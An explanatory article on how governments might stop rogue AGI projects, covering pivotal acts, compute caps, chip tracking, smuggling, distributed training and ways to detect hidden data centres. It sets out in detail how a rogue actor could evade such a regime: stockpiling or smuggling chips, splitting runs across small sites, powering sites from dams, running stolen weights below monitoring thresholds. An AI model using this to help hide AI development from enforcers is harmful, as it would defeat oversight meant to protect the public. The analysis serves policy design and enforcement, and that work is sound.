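# Stopping a rogue AGI project by force of government: the physical steps, the people and the cost

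## What is a pivotal act, and what would a government have to do to carry one out?

A pivotal act is an action with a large, lasting effect that prevents anyone from building a catastrophic AI. The term comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. People who use it worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and still more about superintelligence, which far exceeds them. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill or permanently disempower humanity, and nobody would get a second attempt. If so, it is not enough for careful developers to hold back. Somebody also has to stop the careless ones, because any one of them could do the damage alone.

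In early writing on pivotal acts, the actor was usually an AI company that would use its own powerful AI to stop rogue AGI projects. A government could also try to stop them, using inspectors, police and, as a last resort, aircraft. This would require no new technology, but the government would need money, staff and a way to give those staff a reason to stay.

### The term and its limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, gave the standard definition in *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. He defined pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The word "pivotal" once covered disasters as well, but since November 2021 the entry has used "pivotal act" only for good ones. According to a note in *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, its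 writer made the change, after checking with Yudkowsky, to match how people already used the term. The term had started to spread only about a year earlier, and most people picked it up from context without ever reading the definition, according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*.

The term "pivotal act" is narrow. Curing cancer does not count. Nor does a paper on robotic trucks, even if its writer can argue that unemployed truckers would slow the economy, making countries hostile and leading them to race to build AI. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. A card that slows the dealing by one per cent changes nothing important, because an ace still turns up. A joker that permanently kept every ace from coming up would be pivotal.

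The entry lists a world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a "borderline" example. It gives no reason, but one may be that monitoring stops AGI projects only while someone enforces it, so five years of enforcement would be a delay. Enforcement would be a pivotal act if it lasted until people knew how to build a superintelligence safely, and nobody knows how long that will take.

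### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that about two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by ever weaker actors. He reasons that GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the computation in AI, are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving and publishing the methods for using them. In his view, if all the powerful actors refrained from building AGI, they would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

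Yudkowsky argues that building a safe but weak AI isn't enough, because it wouldn't stop another lab, such as Facebook's, from destroying the world six months later. Whoever builds AGI first must therefore use it to do something big enough to stop everyone else. His stock example is burning all the GPUs in the world with nanomachines. He did not propose doing this, because the machines would have to hunt for chips through a very complicated environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He offered the example as "a mild overestimate" of the power required. He chose one he could disown because he thought every real candidate lay outside the range of policies that respectable people will discuss.

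The example of destroying GPUs is useful for testing whether a proposal would actually stop the next developer. As a physical plan, it is incomplete because factories would make more GPUs. Bombing the factories, the candidate in *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, has a similar problem because people can rebuild them. Either way, somebody must stay and keep watch afterwards, probably for decades.

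*AGI Ruin* also claims that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning pivotal acts that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. Part of the reasoning is that humans cannot carry out a pivotal act unaided, because their opponents do not want to be stopped and "are on roughly the same level as you". That is true of one AI company facing its rivals, but much less true of the United States and China acting together against a company or a small state. Such a coalition would not need superhuman tools to overpower its opponents, at least while building AGI still takes resources that are hard to hide.

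### Critch's objection and the replies

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects to AI developers planning a pivotal act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Once a laboratory intends to burn everybody's GPUs, its competitors have good reason to fear that it will do something drastic and destroy the world by mistake, so they hurry to build AGI first. The laboratory also has to hire people who are willing to violate property law and national borders. Its chief executive must then wonder whether one of them will leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company for what that person considers the greater good.

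Critch still wants the outcome, which he sketches as an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this system on the world, it would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each built and installed parts of it in their own jurisdictions, Critch would call it a pivotal process. He thinks that would be safer and more feasible, though he does not predict that humanity will manage it.

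Yudkowsky replied beneath the essay, asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, what violence they would inflict on countries that refused, and whether the plan included drones to kill political leaders who resisted. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these things are, and that a vague proposal only sounds milder. Another commenter argued that a non-nuclear pulse weapon probably still needs a chemical warhead, in which case the immune system would be a set of missiles and every false alarm would launch one. If the missiles were in the United States and the suspected AI was in China, somebody would have to decide whether to fire into China.

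Other critics doubted that governments would act at all. In 2022 there was no worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more deadly, even though plagues are easy to imagine and far less money was at stake than in AI. On this view, a single determined laboratory is more likely to succeed than a committee of states. But a laboratory that destroyed the world's GPUs would make an enemy of every government on Earth, and to keep the factories shut it would have to defeat their armies or take over their functions. Critch's objection and Yudkowsky's questions therefore both suggest that the work requires a government, or something acting as one. States already carry out monitoring, inspection and the use of force across borders, with varying success, using people they already pay.

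A year later, Yudkowsky proposed a version for governments in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for *TIME*. He called for governments to cap the computing power that anyone, including militaries, may use to train an AI, and to lower the cap as methods improve. They would also track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and be less afraid of a shooting war than of a breach of the ban.

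### The question in physical terms

An airstrike is a single event, and a commenter on *Orienting Toward Wizard Power*, an essay by johnswentworth, asked what else would be needed. In the same discussion, one participant recommended thinking of pivotal acts that need no AI as an exercise. Another replied that most of them amount to damaging civilisation so badly that it cannot build large data centres. An alternative might be to demonstrate the danger of AI as convincingly as the atomic bombings of 1945 demonstrated the danger of nuclear war.

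The comment assumes that alternative, in which most people are convinced and the government steps in. It asks what physically happens when a rogue actor (any state, company, group or person breaching an enforced ban or limit) tries to build an AGI. It also asks what happens when somebody tries 20 or 40 years later, after better chips and algorithms have made the attempt far cheaper. It wants to establish who is involved, what each of them does and what keeps them doing it for decades, as well as what infrastructure they need, where it comes from and who maintains it. It also asks for the annual budget and headcount. It then asks for the smallest intervention that would make the same things happen. Someone at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research replied separately that people there and at the AI Futures Project do think about this kind of question, though the writer would quibble over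 the importance of some parts.

The premise of a convinced public is generous, since it removes the political obstacle that defeats most proposals. A convinced public would make an enforcement agency possible, but some states might still defy it. The governments of 1945 understood very well what nuclear weapons could do, and several of them went on to build their own.

### Chips, training and FLOP

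The two most detailed designs for such a regime are MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). Both use a few technical terms.

Developers train an AI model by running a program that works through enormous amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Running the finished model is called inference. The distinction matters to an enforcer because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but the finished model is a file that anyone who gets hold of it can copy.

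Compute is the computing power used for either purpose. Engineers measure the total computation of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. They compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If it achieves half of that in practice, a run of 10^24 FLOP would keep one chip busy for 63 years, or a thousand chips for 23 days.

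Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach a given capability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that it halves the compute needed every year. After ten years the requirement has fallen about a thousandfold, so a result that once took a thousand chips 23 days takes one chip 23 days. Faster chips further reduce the number needed. This is why the comment asks about 20 and 40 years separately, and why a limit written in FLOP becomes less strict over time unless someone revises it.

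### Two designs

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council, because they estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. On the assumptions above, sixteen H100s would need two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, since better algorithms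 would otherwise make the thresholds less effective. It would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and disrupt their projects if necessary. People could go on using today's AI. Scher and colleagues believe that this would suffice if governments adopted it now, but they say that further advances could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

*Plan A* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The world's computing power keeps growing, but the two governments hold back algorithmic progress and require research ideas to be public. One critic objects to that openness because somebody may publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and by then it will be too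 late to regulate data centres. The group replies that *Plan A* already makes significant attempts to slow algorithms, and that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It also offers a stricter alternative, Plan S, which it says might even be better. Enforcers would do different work under *Plan A* than under the MIRI draft. The MIRI draft makes it a violation to keep even seventeen H100s in an unmonitored warehouse, while *Plan A* requires inspectors to watch a growing number of large, legal data centres and make sure that nobody misuses them.

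## What would a rogue AGI project need, and what traces would it leave?

The seventeen H100s that would breach the MIRI draft would take about 1,900 years to repeat the largest training run on public record. That run produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that it used about 5×10^26 FLOP. The owner of seventeen chips therefore couldn't come close to building a frontier model, at least without a finished one to copy.

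Four kinds of actor could run a rogue AGI project: a state that refuses to join the agreement, a state that signs it and cheats, a company or wealthy group that defies the law of the country it works in, and a small group that gets hold of a finished model's weights and so doesn't need to train one. These actors differ in what they can afford and how much they have to hide, but anyone training a large model needs roughly the same things.

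### What a training run takes

Training takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why a regulator would concentrate on compute. People can easily copy data, algorithms and model weights, but a government can find chips, count them and deny people access to them, and very few companies can make them.

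The chips also need very fast connections to one another. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then pool their corrections to the weights before the next step begins. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, for a model with 671 billion weights, one exchange of corrections would take about eight days over a home internet connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. At that rate, the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take some 5,000 years. Developers therefore usually put their chips in one building or campus and spend heavily on the network between them.

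Each chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a set of first-draft proposals for a worldwide halt. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator must release outdoors. The signs visible from above are cooling units, a row of backup diesel generators along the building and a substation, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to reading satellite images.

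A state could put its data centre inside a mountain, but it would still have to bring in power. The Cheyenne Mountain Complex, the American command bunker that houses NORAD, has diesel generators that could probably run about 10,000 of the most advanced chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that running them would take about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would take 20. A nuclear reactor would remove the need for fuel trucks, but states already have practice in watching for new reactors.

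Heavy electrical equipment is also slow to arrive. Quartz (2026) reported an average wait of 128 weeks for large transformers, and waits of up to seven years for gas turbines. A determined buyer can move faster. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), land clearing for the data centre of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, began in February 2025, and by October the site had 278,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images from September showed 121 new chillers, and gas turbines going up just across the state border in Mississippi. But the owner of Colossus 2 could order all this openly, while a rogue actor would have to buy the same scarce equipment from suppliers who might ask what it was for.

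How scarce the people are depends on what they have to do. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people can improve AI algorithms, but notes that a cautious estimate would be much higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. However, a project that copies a published method needs good engineers more than it needs inventors. For example, the open project Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026).

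### The example in numbers

A rogue actor would need about 116,000 H100-equivalents to repeat the Grok 4 run, which took 5×10^26 operations, in 100 days. At a practical speed of 5×10^14 operations a second, one H100 performs about 4.3×10^21 operations in that time (8.64 million seconds).

Colossus 2 provides a basis for estimating the example's power and capital cost. In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it held 1.112 million H100-equivalents, with 946 megawatts (MW) of power for the computing equipment and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. That is about 850 watts and $32,000 per H100-equivalent, so the example would need 99 MW and $3.7 billion. Cooling and other overheads would add 20 to 40 per cent to the power, based on the ratios in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Running at 130 MW for a hundred days would use about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity,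 which at ten cents a kilowatt-hour would cost $31 million, less than a hundredth of the capital cost.

These figures assume recent Nvidia chips, and an actor who cannot get them pays more. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 MW and $6.4 billion. That is about two and a half times the power and cost per unit of computing capacity in the Nvidia figures.

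Frontier training runs have also grown since Grok 4. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the leading models of 2026 were trained with about 1.3×10^27 FLOP. The companies have not published the figure, so this estimate is rougher than the one for Grok 4.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, recent Nvidia chips | 116,000 | 99 MW | $3.7 billion |
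| The same run at Horinger's ratios | 116,000 | 243 MW | $9.2 billion |
| 1.3×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, recent Nvidia chips | 301,000 | 256 MW | $9.7 billion |
| Colossus 2 in August 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |

On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could complete the 2025 run in about ten days and the 2026 run in 27. In August 2024 the largest data centre in the world had only 80,000 H100-equivalents, too few for the example. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since then, and its list now includes more than twenty sites larger than the example. A rogue site of that size would therefore look much like any other new data centre. It would draw about an eighth as much power as the city of San Diego. Epoch AI, which works mainly from commercial satellite images, permits and company statements, finds data centres harder to spot below about 100 MW, which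 is almost exactly what the example would draw, though intelligence agencies can search more thoroughly.

An actor willing to wait longer would also need fewer chips. A year-long run would take about 32,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $1 billion and draw 27 MW. Legal developers have good reason to avoid such slow runs, because a competitor with newer chips would overtake them. A strict ban removes most competitors and so makes a slow run more attractive, though enforcers then have a year to notice it. Lower-precision arithmetic would also reduce the number of chips. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, which would cut the requirement for a 100-day run to about 58,000 chips if everything else went equally well. However, the example leaves out the experiments and failed attempts that come before a successful run, which would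 need additional computation.

Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. The figure of 5×10^26 FLOP is for Grok 4, one company's model in 2025, and AGI could need far more or far less. Barnett points out that researchers cannot tell before training an AI system what it will be able to do, and that people may recognise a dangerous threshold only after crossing it. So an enforcer cannot safely ignore a site just because it is too small to repeat the Grok 4 run. The requirement also falls as chips and methods improve.

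### Who could put it together

A state that never joined the agreement could build its data centre in plain view, because it would have no inspectors to deceive. It would also have a power grid and an army to guard the site. Its main difficulty would be getting chips, since the coalition would refuse to sell it any. But companies have already installed large numbers of chips outside the United States and China. Epoch AI lists a site at Nusajaya in Malaysia with 280,000 H100-equivalents, and in mid-2026 it projected that one in the United Arab Emirates would have 250,000 by December. Nothing suggests that either government would defy a ban, but a government that did might be able to seize all the hardware it needed from data centres on its own soil. Barnett thinks that the coalition could manage a few such states through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, but that tracking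 could become infeasible if they held enough chips.

A state that signs and then cheats has to hide its project, but it has more ways of doing so. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips if they see a ban coming, and that some may already keep large numbers in military data centres that they will not open to inspectors. The state could also hide its researchers inside a classified programme. It would not need a large share of the world's chips. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. By Epoch AI's count, the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 235,000, at least twice what the example needs. Many different owners would presumably hold those chips, mostly in small lots. A cheating state could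 hardly collect them all, though it might not need to if it had started stockpiling early.

A company or a wealthy group could perhaps find $3.7 billion, but it would be much more exposed. Its suppliers keep records, it buys its electricity from a utility, and it cannot keep the police out. Its best chance would be a smaller run, and the Marin project shows how large a run a modest organisation can undertake. Open Athena announced in September 2026 that Marin had started to train a model using computing time donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. The model has 535 billion weights but uses 23 billion of them on each token (a word or part of a word), and it will be trained on 18 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so the run needs about 2.5×10^24 FLOP. About 640 H100s could do that in the three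 months planned.

This is a two-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and two and a half times the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban training altogether. A nonprofit with one generous donor can already exceed that limit with hardware that draws less than a megawatt, too little for anyone to find the run by looking for power lines and rows of chillers.

### Many small sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways to train an AI model without one big site. A developer can spread a training run over several clusters of chips (distributed training) or use machines lent by a community of contributors (decentralised training). Kryś and colleagues warn that these methods make AI projects harder to detect and shut down.

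A state would probably prefer distributed training, since it could own all the sites and connect them with its own cables. Large companies have lawful reasons to develop the same technique. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds that a company could train one model with 10 gigawatts of power drawn from many places, which would allow a run of 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. However, splitting a run makes it less efficient. In experiments with methods that let sites exchange corrections less often, going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, according to Epoch AI. If that held for the example, eight sites would need 174,000 H100-equivalents between them, and each would draw less than 20 MW. Each site would stand out less than a single large one, but the state would need about 50% more chips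 and would have staff at eight sites who might talk.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest decentralised training run so far. The run trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, or a thousandth of the Grok 4 run. It had about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to Clark in *ImportAI 449*. Each participant trained a copy of the model for 30 steps, compressed the resulting changes more than 146-fold and uploaded them to cloud storage. Everyone then downloaded the changes that a validator had selected, averaged them and started again. Anybody with suitable chips could join or leave.

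The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens in an ordinary data centre, scored 65.6 per cent. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Clark judges that people would have been pleased with the new model in 2023 or 2024. The participants also used large machines. On Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, eight chips of that generation equal about 20 H100s, so every participant would have exceeded the MIRI draft's limit of 16.

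Consumer hardware can also train models, but only on a smaller scale. *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. The run reached 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster, even though machines dropped out 607 times. By the same six-operations rule, it took about 2.6×10^22 FLOP. At that output per contributor, repeating the Grok 4 run in 100 days would take about 2.6 million contributors, before counting the losses from using so many machines.

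Most people's devices are much weaker than a good graphics card. *Plan A* estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The post concedes that the Chinese government might barely manage to enlist that many, but argues that it could not do so in secret. That seems right for phones and laptops, but the argument is less reassuring about a few dozen owners of data-centre chips, who would need far fewer accomplices.

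Decentralised training runs are still much smaller than frontier runs, but they are growing faster. Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because somebody has to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, had enough capacity at its peak for a run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the Grok 4 run. The Bitcoin network, whose participants earn money, has equipment worth about $30 billion. The same sum spent on AI chips would pay for a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. A decentralised project that paid its contributors could thus grow much larger than one that relied on volunteers, though payments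 to thousands of people would also leave a trail.

### Starting from finished weights

A small group cannot repeat a frontier training run, but it may only need to run a model that has already been trained. Barnett writes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of only a few. Training needs more chips mostly because it involves far more text. It takes only about three times as much computation per token as running the model, but the developer has to process trillions of tokens within a few months, whereas a user with one task may need only thousands. The chips must have enough memory to hold the weights. Beyond that, having fewer chips mainly means waiting longer or running fewer copies.

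Anyone can download the weights of the top open models, which take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. The MIRI draft would leave a cluster of sixteen H100s unmonitored, and its 1.28 terabytes of memory are just enough to run such a model. The cluster would use about as much electricity as sixteen American homes. Using an open model would also save a rogue group the cost of training, which Astral Codex Ten puts at more than $100 million for the latest ones. Stealing the weights of a more capable model would save it much more.

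What the group gains depends on what the model can already do. Barnett thinks existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. Sixteen chips can run only a tiny fraction of the copies that a large company can, so a group that needed thousands of AI workers at once would still need a data centre. Barnett worries most about a model that could automate AI research, because its users could find more efficient training methods just by running it. The group could then train a more dangerous successor with far fewer chips than previously thought necessary.

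Once such a model exists, it is hard to be sure that it has been deleted. Developers routinely save many copies of the weights during training and spread them over many chips. Even a government that destroyed every copy could not prove it to its rivals, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. If the weights got out, the enforcers would have to monitor every cluster able to run the model, even those with only a handful of chips. Barnett thinks this would be much harder than controlling training, and he therefore thinks governments should prevent anyone from training the model.

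## How would governments find the chips and the hidden sites?

Most of the world's AI chips would be easy to find, because their owners have never tried to hide them. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so American officials could do much of the search by visiting companies in their own country. The small share of chips whose owners want to keep them secret would be harder to find, especially if a government is helping to hide them.

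Each government would have to find the chips on its own territory, where it can demand paperwork and send in the police. It would then have to check, mostly from outside, that other governments had not kept some back. An appendix to the MIRI draft rates the available methods for both jobs. The table lists the cluster sizes, in H100-equivalents, at which Scher and colleagues consider each method very useful. "None" means they consider it a partial help at best.

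| Method | Searching at home | Checking on another state |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory declarations | 16 and above | 16 and above |
| Sales records | 1,000 and above | 16 and above |
| Inspections | 100 and above | 100 and above |
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 and above | 10,000 and above |
| Electricity data | None | 10,000 and above |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 and above | None |
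| Whistleblowers | None | 16 and above |
| Black-market monitoring | 16 to 100 | 16 to 10,000 |
| Sting operations | 16 to 100 | None |

### Declarations and deadlines

The search would start with a legal order requiring anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to report them to their own government, which would share the information with the coalition. The government could make this easier to accept by buying the chips, or by letting owners keep them in a monitored building with subsidised electricity. Scher and colleagues propose that it also buy broken chips, so that nobody could repair them and use them elsewhere.

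Declarations would account for every owner with a business to lose, including all the large technology companies, but they would miss anyone who lies. The appendix rates them highly for checking on another state, though their value there is indirect. A state that cheats will leave its secret site off the list, but once it has signed that list, a single unlisted cluster is a violation, and nobody has to prove what the chips were for.

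Officials would go to the biggest sites first. On the first day they would start watching every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly to stop anyone from removing chips. They would have to reach clusters above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Most chips sit in a few very large data centres, so the first days would cover most of the world's computing capacity.

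The deadlines roughly match the time a cluster would need to complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second, twice the practical speed used earlier for the Grok 4 example. At that speed, 10,000 chips need 1.2 days, 1,000 need 12 days, 100 need 117 days and 16 need two years. The match is close only for the smallest clusters in each group, because larger ones would finish sooner. An owner of 9,000 chips could finish in 31 hours, but officials would have ten days to find the chips. However, 10^24 FLOP is a low limit, and the same chips would take 21 months to repeat the Grok 4 run.

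### Following the sales

To catch false declarations, officials would compare them with sales records. They would ask chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and server builders such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo, who had bought AI hardware over the previous few years. If a company had bought 4,000 chips and declared 3,000, officials would visit to ask about the other 1,000. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of these records. Scher and colleagues think this would still give some protection against secret state projects, because even a classified programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

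That assumption is reasonable for American chips, but it will become less reassuring as China buys fewer of them. Constantin (2026) reports in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* that the Chinese government is planning a national network of data centres with 80 per cent homegrown technology. Nvidia's sales records would not help find the homegrown chips. The coalition would have to rely on Chinese companies' records or count the chips as they left Chinese factories.

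Sales records also stop at the first buyer, which smugglers exploit. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results give some evidence of how well a government can trace chips that people want to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents publicly alleged to have been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. After allowing for false allegations and undetected smuggling, it estimates that 660,000 reached China, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total compute.

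Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found about 86,000. Nobody has established in court where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none reached China. Inspections by the manufacturer do not always prevent diversion. One broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI counts all 2,400 chips in it as diverted.

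Customs and procurement records tend to reveal much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used them to identify 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, half a per cent of the alleged Supermicro sales. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, which the sellers had bundled into much larger contracts. This work is cheap and investigators can do it from abroad, but it only works if someone has described the goods honestly on a form.

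The Deep View, citing Reuters, reports that American agents have hidden location trackers in shipments of AI chips that they suspected were bound for China. Police could also pose as buyers or sellers, though Scher and colleagues would confine such stings to a government's own territory because other states would object. Chip makers could add location tracking to the firmware, the software built into each chip, but owners could refuse the update, and a capable state could probably defeat the tracking.

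Well-informed officials can badly underestimate smuggling. When Bloomberg reported plans for data centres in Xinjiang with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, people familiar with American investigations had not heard of the projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. They also doubted that any organised network could get more than 100,000 such chips into one country. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 466,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

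The smuggling record does not show that China could hide half a million chips from inspectors. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, so their owners have little reason to hide them from their own government, and an honest Chinese search would presumably find most of them in ordinary data centres. If the search were dishonest, American officials would struggle to work out how many chips were missing by subtracting the number China declared from the number it had acquired, because the second number is too uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for it spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for eleven projects like the Grok 4 example.

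### Looking for heat and power

Chips in a crate can't be traced beyond their paperwork, but they become easier to find when somebody switches them on. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies can usually spot a site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents from above by its heat, buildings and substation. They don't need the host state's permission to do this, and smaller governments can check the results using commercial images.

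Recognising a data centre is easier than knowing whether it is illegal. According to a report described by George Washington University, more than 250 AI data centres had been built or announced in China by mid-2024. A rogue operator could also use a building that already has a reason to draw a lot of power. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants need transmission lines as large as those for a big data centre, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody has converted it. An operator could bury the lines, but that would take a long time and the digging would be visible from space.

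Electricity data would help narrow the list. Governments can get it from their own utilities, and may share it with other governments more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. The data would not reveal a site that makes its own power. In one branch of *Plan A*, China builds its covert project under a hydroelectric dam, presumably so that the site needs no new power line or fuel deliveries. Both methods lose most of their value below about 10,000 chips.

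An operator may be able to hide any one of these signs. *Are you secretly training AI?* (Cankaya, 2024) argues that hiding a large site's power use, cooling, hardware and network traffic all at once would be much harder. That is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and does not test the claim on real sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that even a project split among many smaller sites would be very unlikely to stay secret. MIRI drafted the agreement that such a project would evade, so it would be worth having someone outside MIRI try to design a split project that could stay secret.

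### Informers, spies and inspectors

A secret data centre needs AI researchers, operators, hardware suppliers and people to repair the cooling, and any of them might talk. If a project employs 500 people, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 39 per cent. With 50 people, it falls to 5 per cent. A state that wanted secrecy would therefore use as few people as possible and choose them for loyalty.

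At home, police and regulators could interview people in the industry. Abroad, the host government would probably choose whom foreign inspectors could interview. This may be why Scher and colleagues rate interviews highly for a domestic search and whistleblowers highly for checking on another state. The agreement they propose would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. They cite a 1992 American law as a precedent, which set aside up to 750 visas for weapons scientists from the former Soviet Union. Governments could also pay for information, although this might look like bribing people to betray their country.

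Scher and colleagues expect informers to come forward because people on a secret superintelligence project may be frightened of it. Perhaps some would be, but staff could also believe that their country was in a race and that the other side was cheating too.

Spies could look for the people who do not come forward. The MIRI draft would leave spying to national agencies, which would continue it for their own reasons, rather than create an international intelligence service. Its technical body would have an office to receive secrets from those agencies and keep them confidential. An IFP publication recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without any other country's cooperation. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but also flood analysts with disinformation, so human sources will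 matter more. In a search for hidden sites, that would mean more satellite images but also more false leads from a state trying to mislead inspectors.

Inspectors would eventually have to enter suspected sites. Under the draft agreement, a member could demand a challenge inspection of any suspicious location in another member's territory. Inspectors who reached a working data centre would recognise it immediately from the server racks and cooling equipment. But they would not find sites that nobody suspected, and they might arrive after the equipment had been trucked away.

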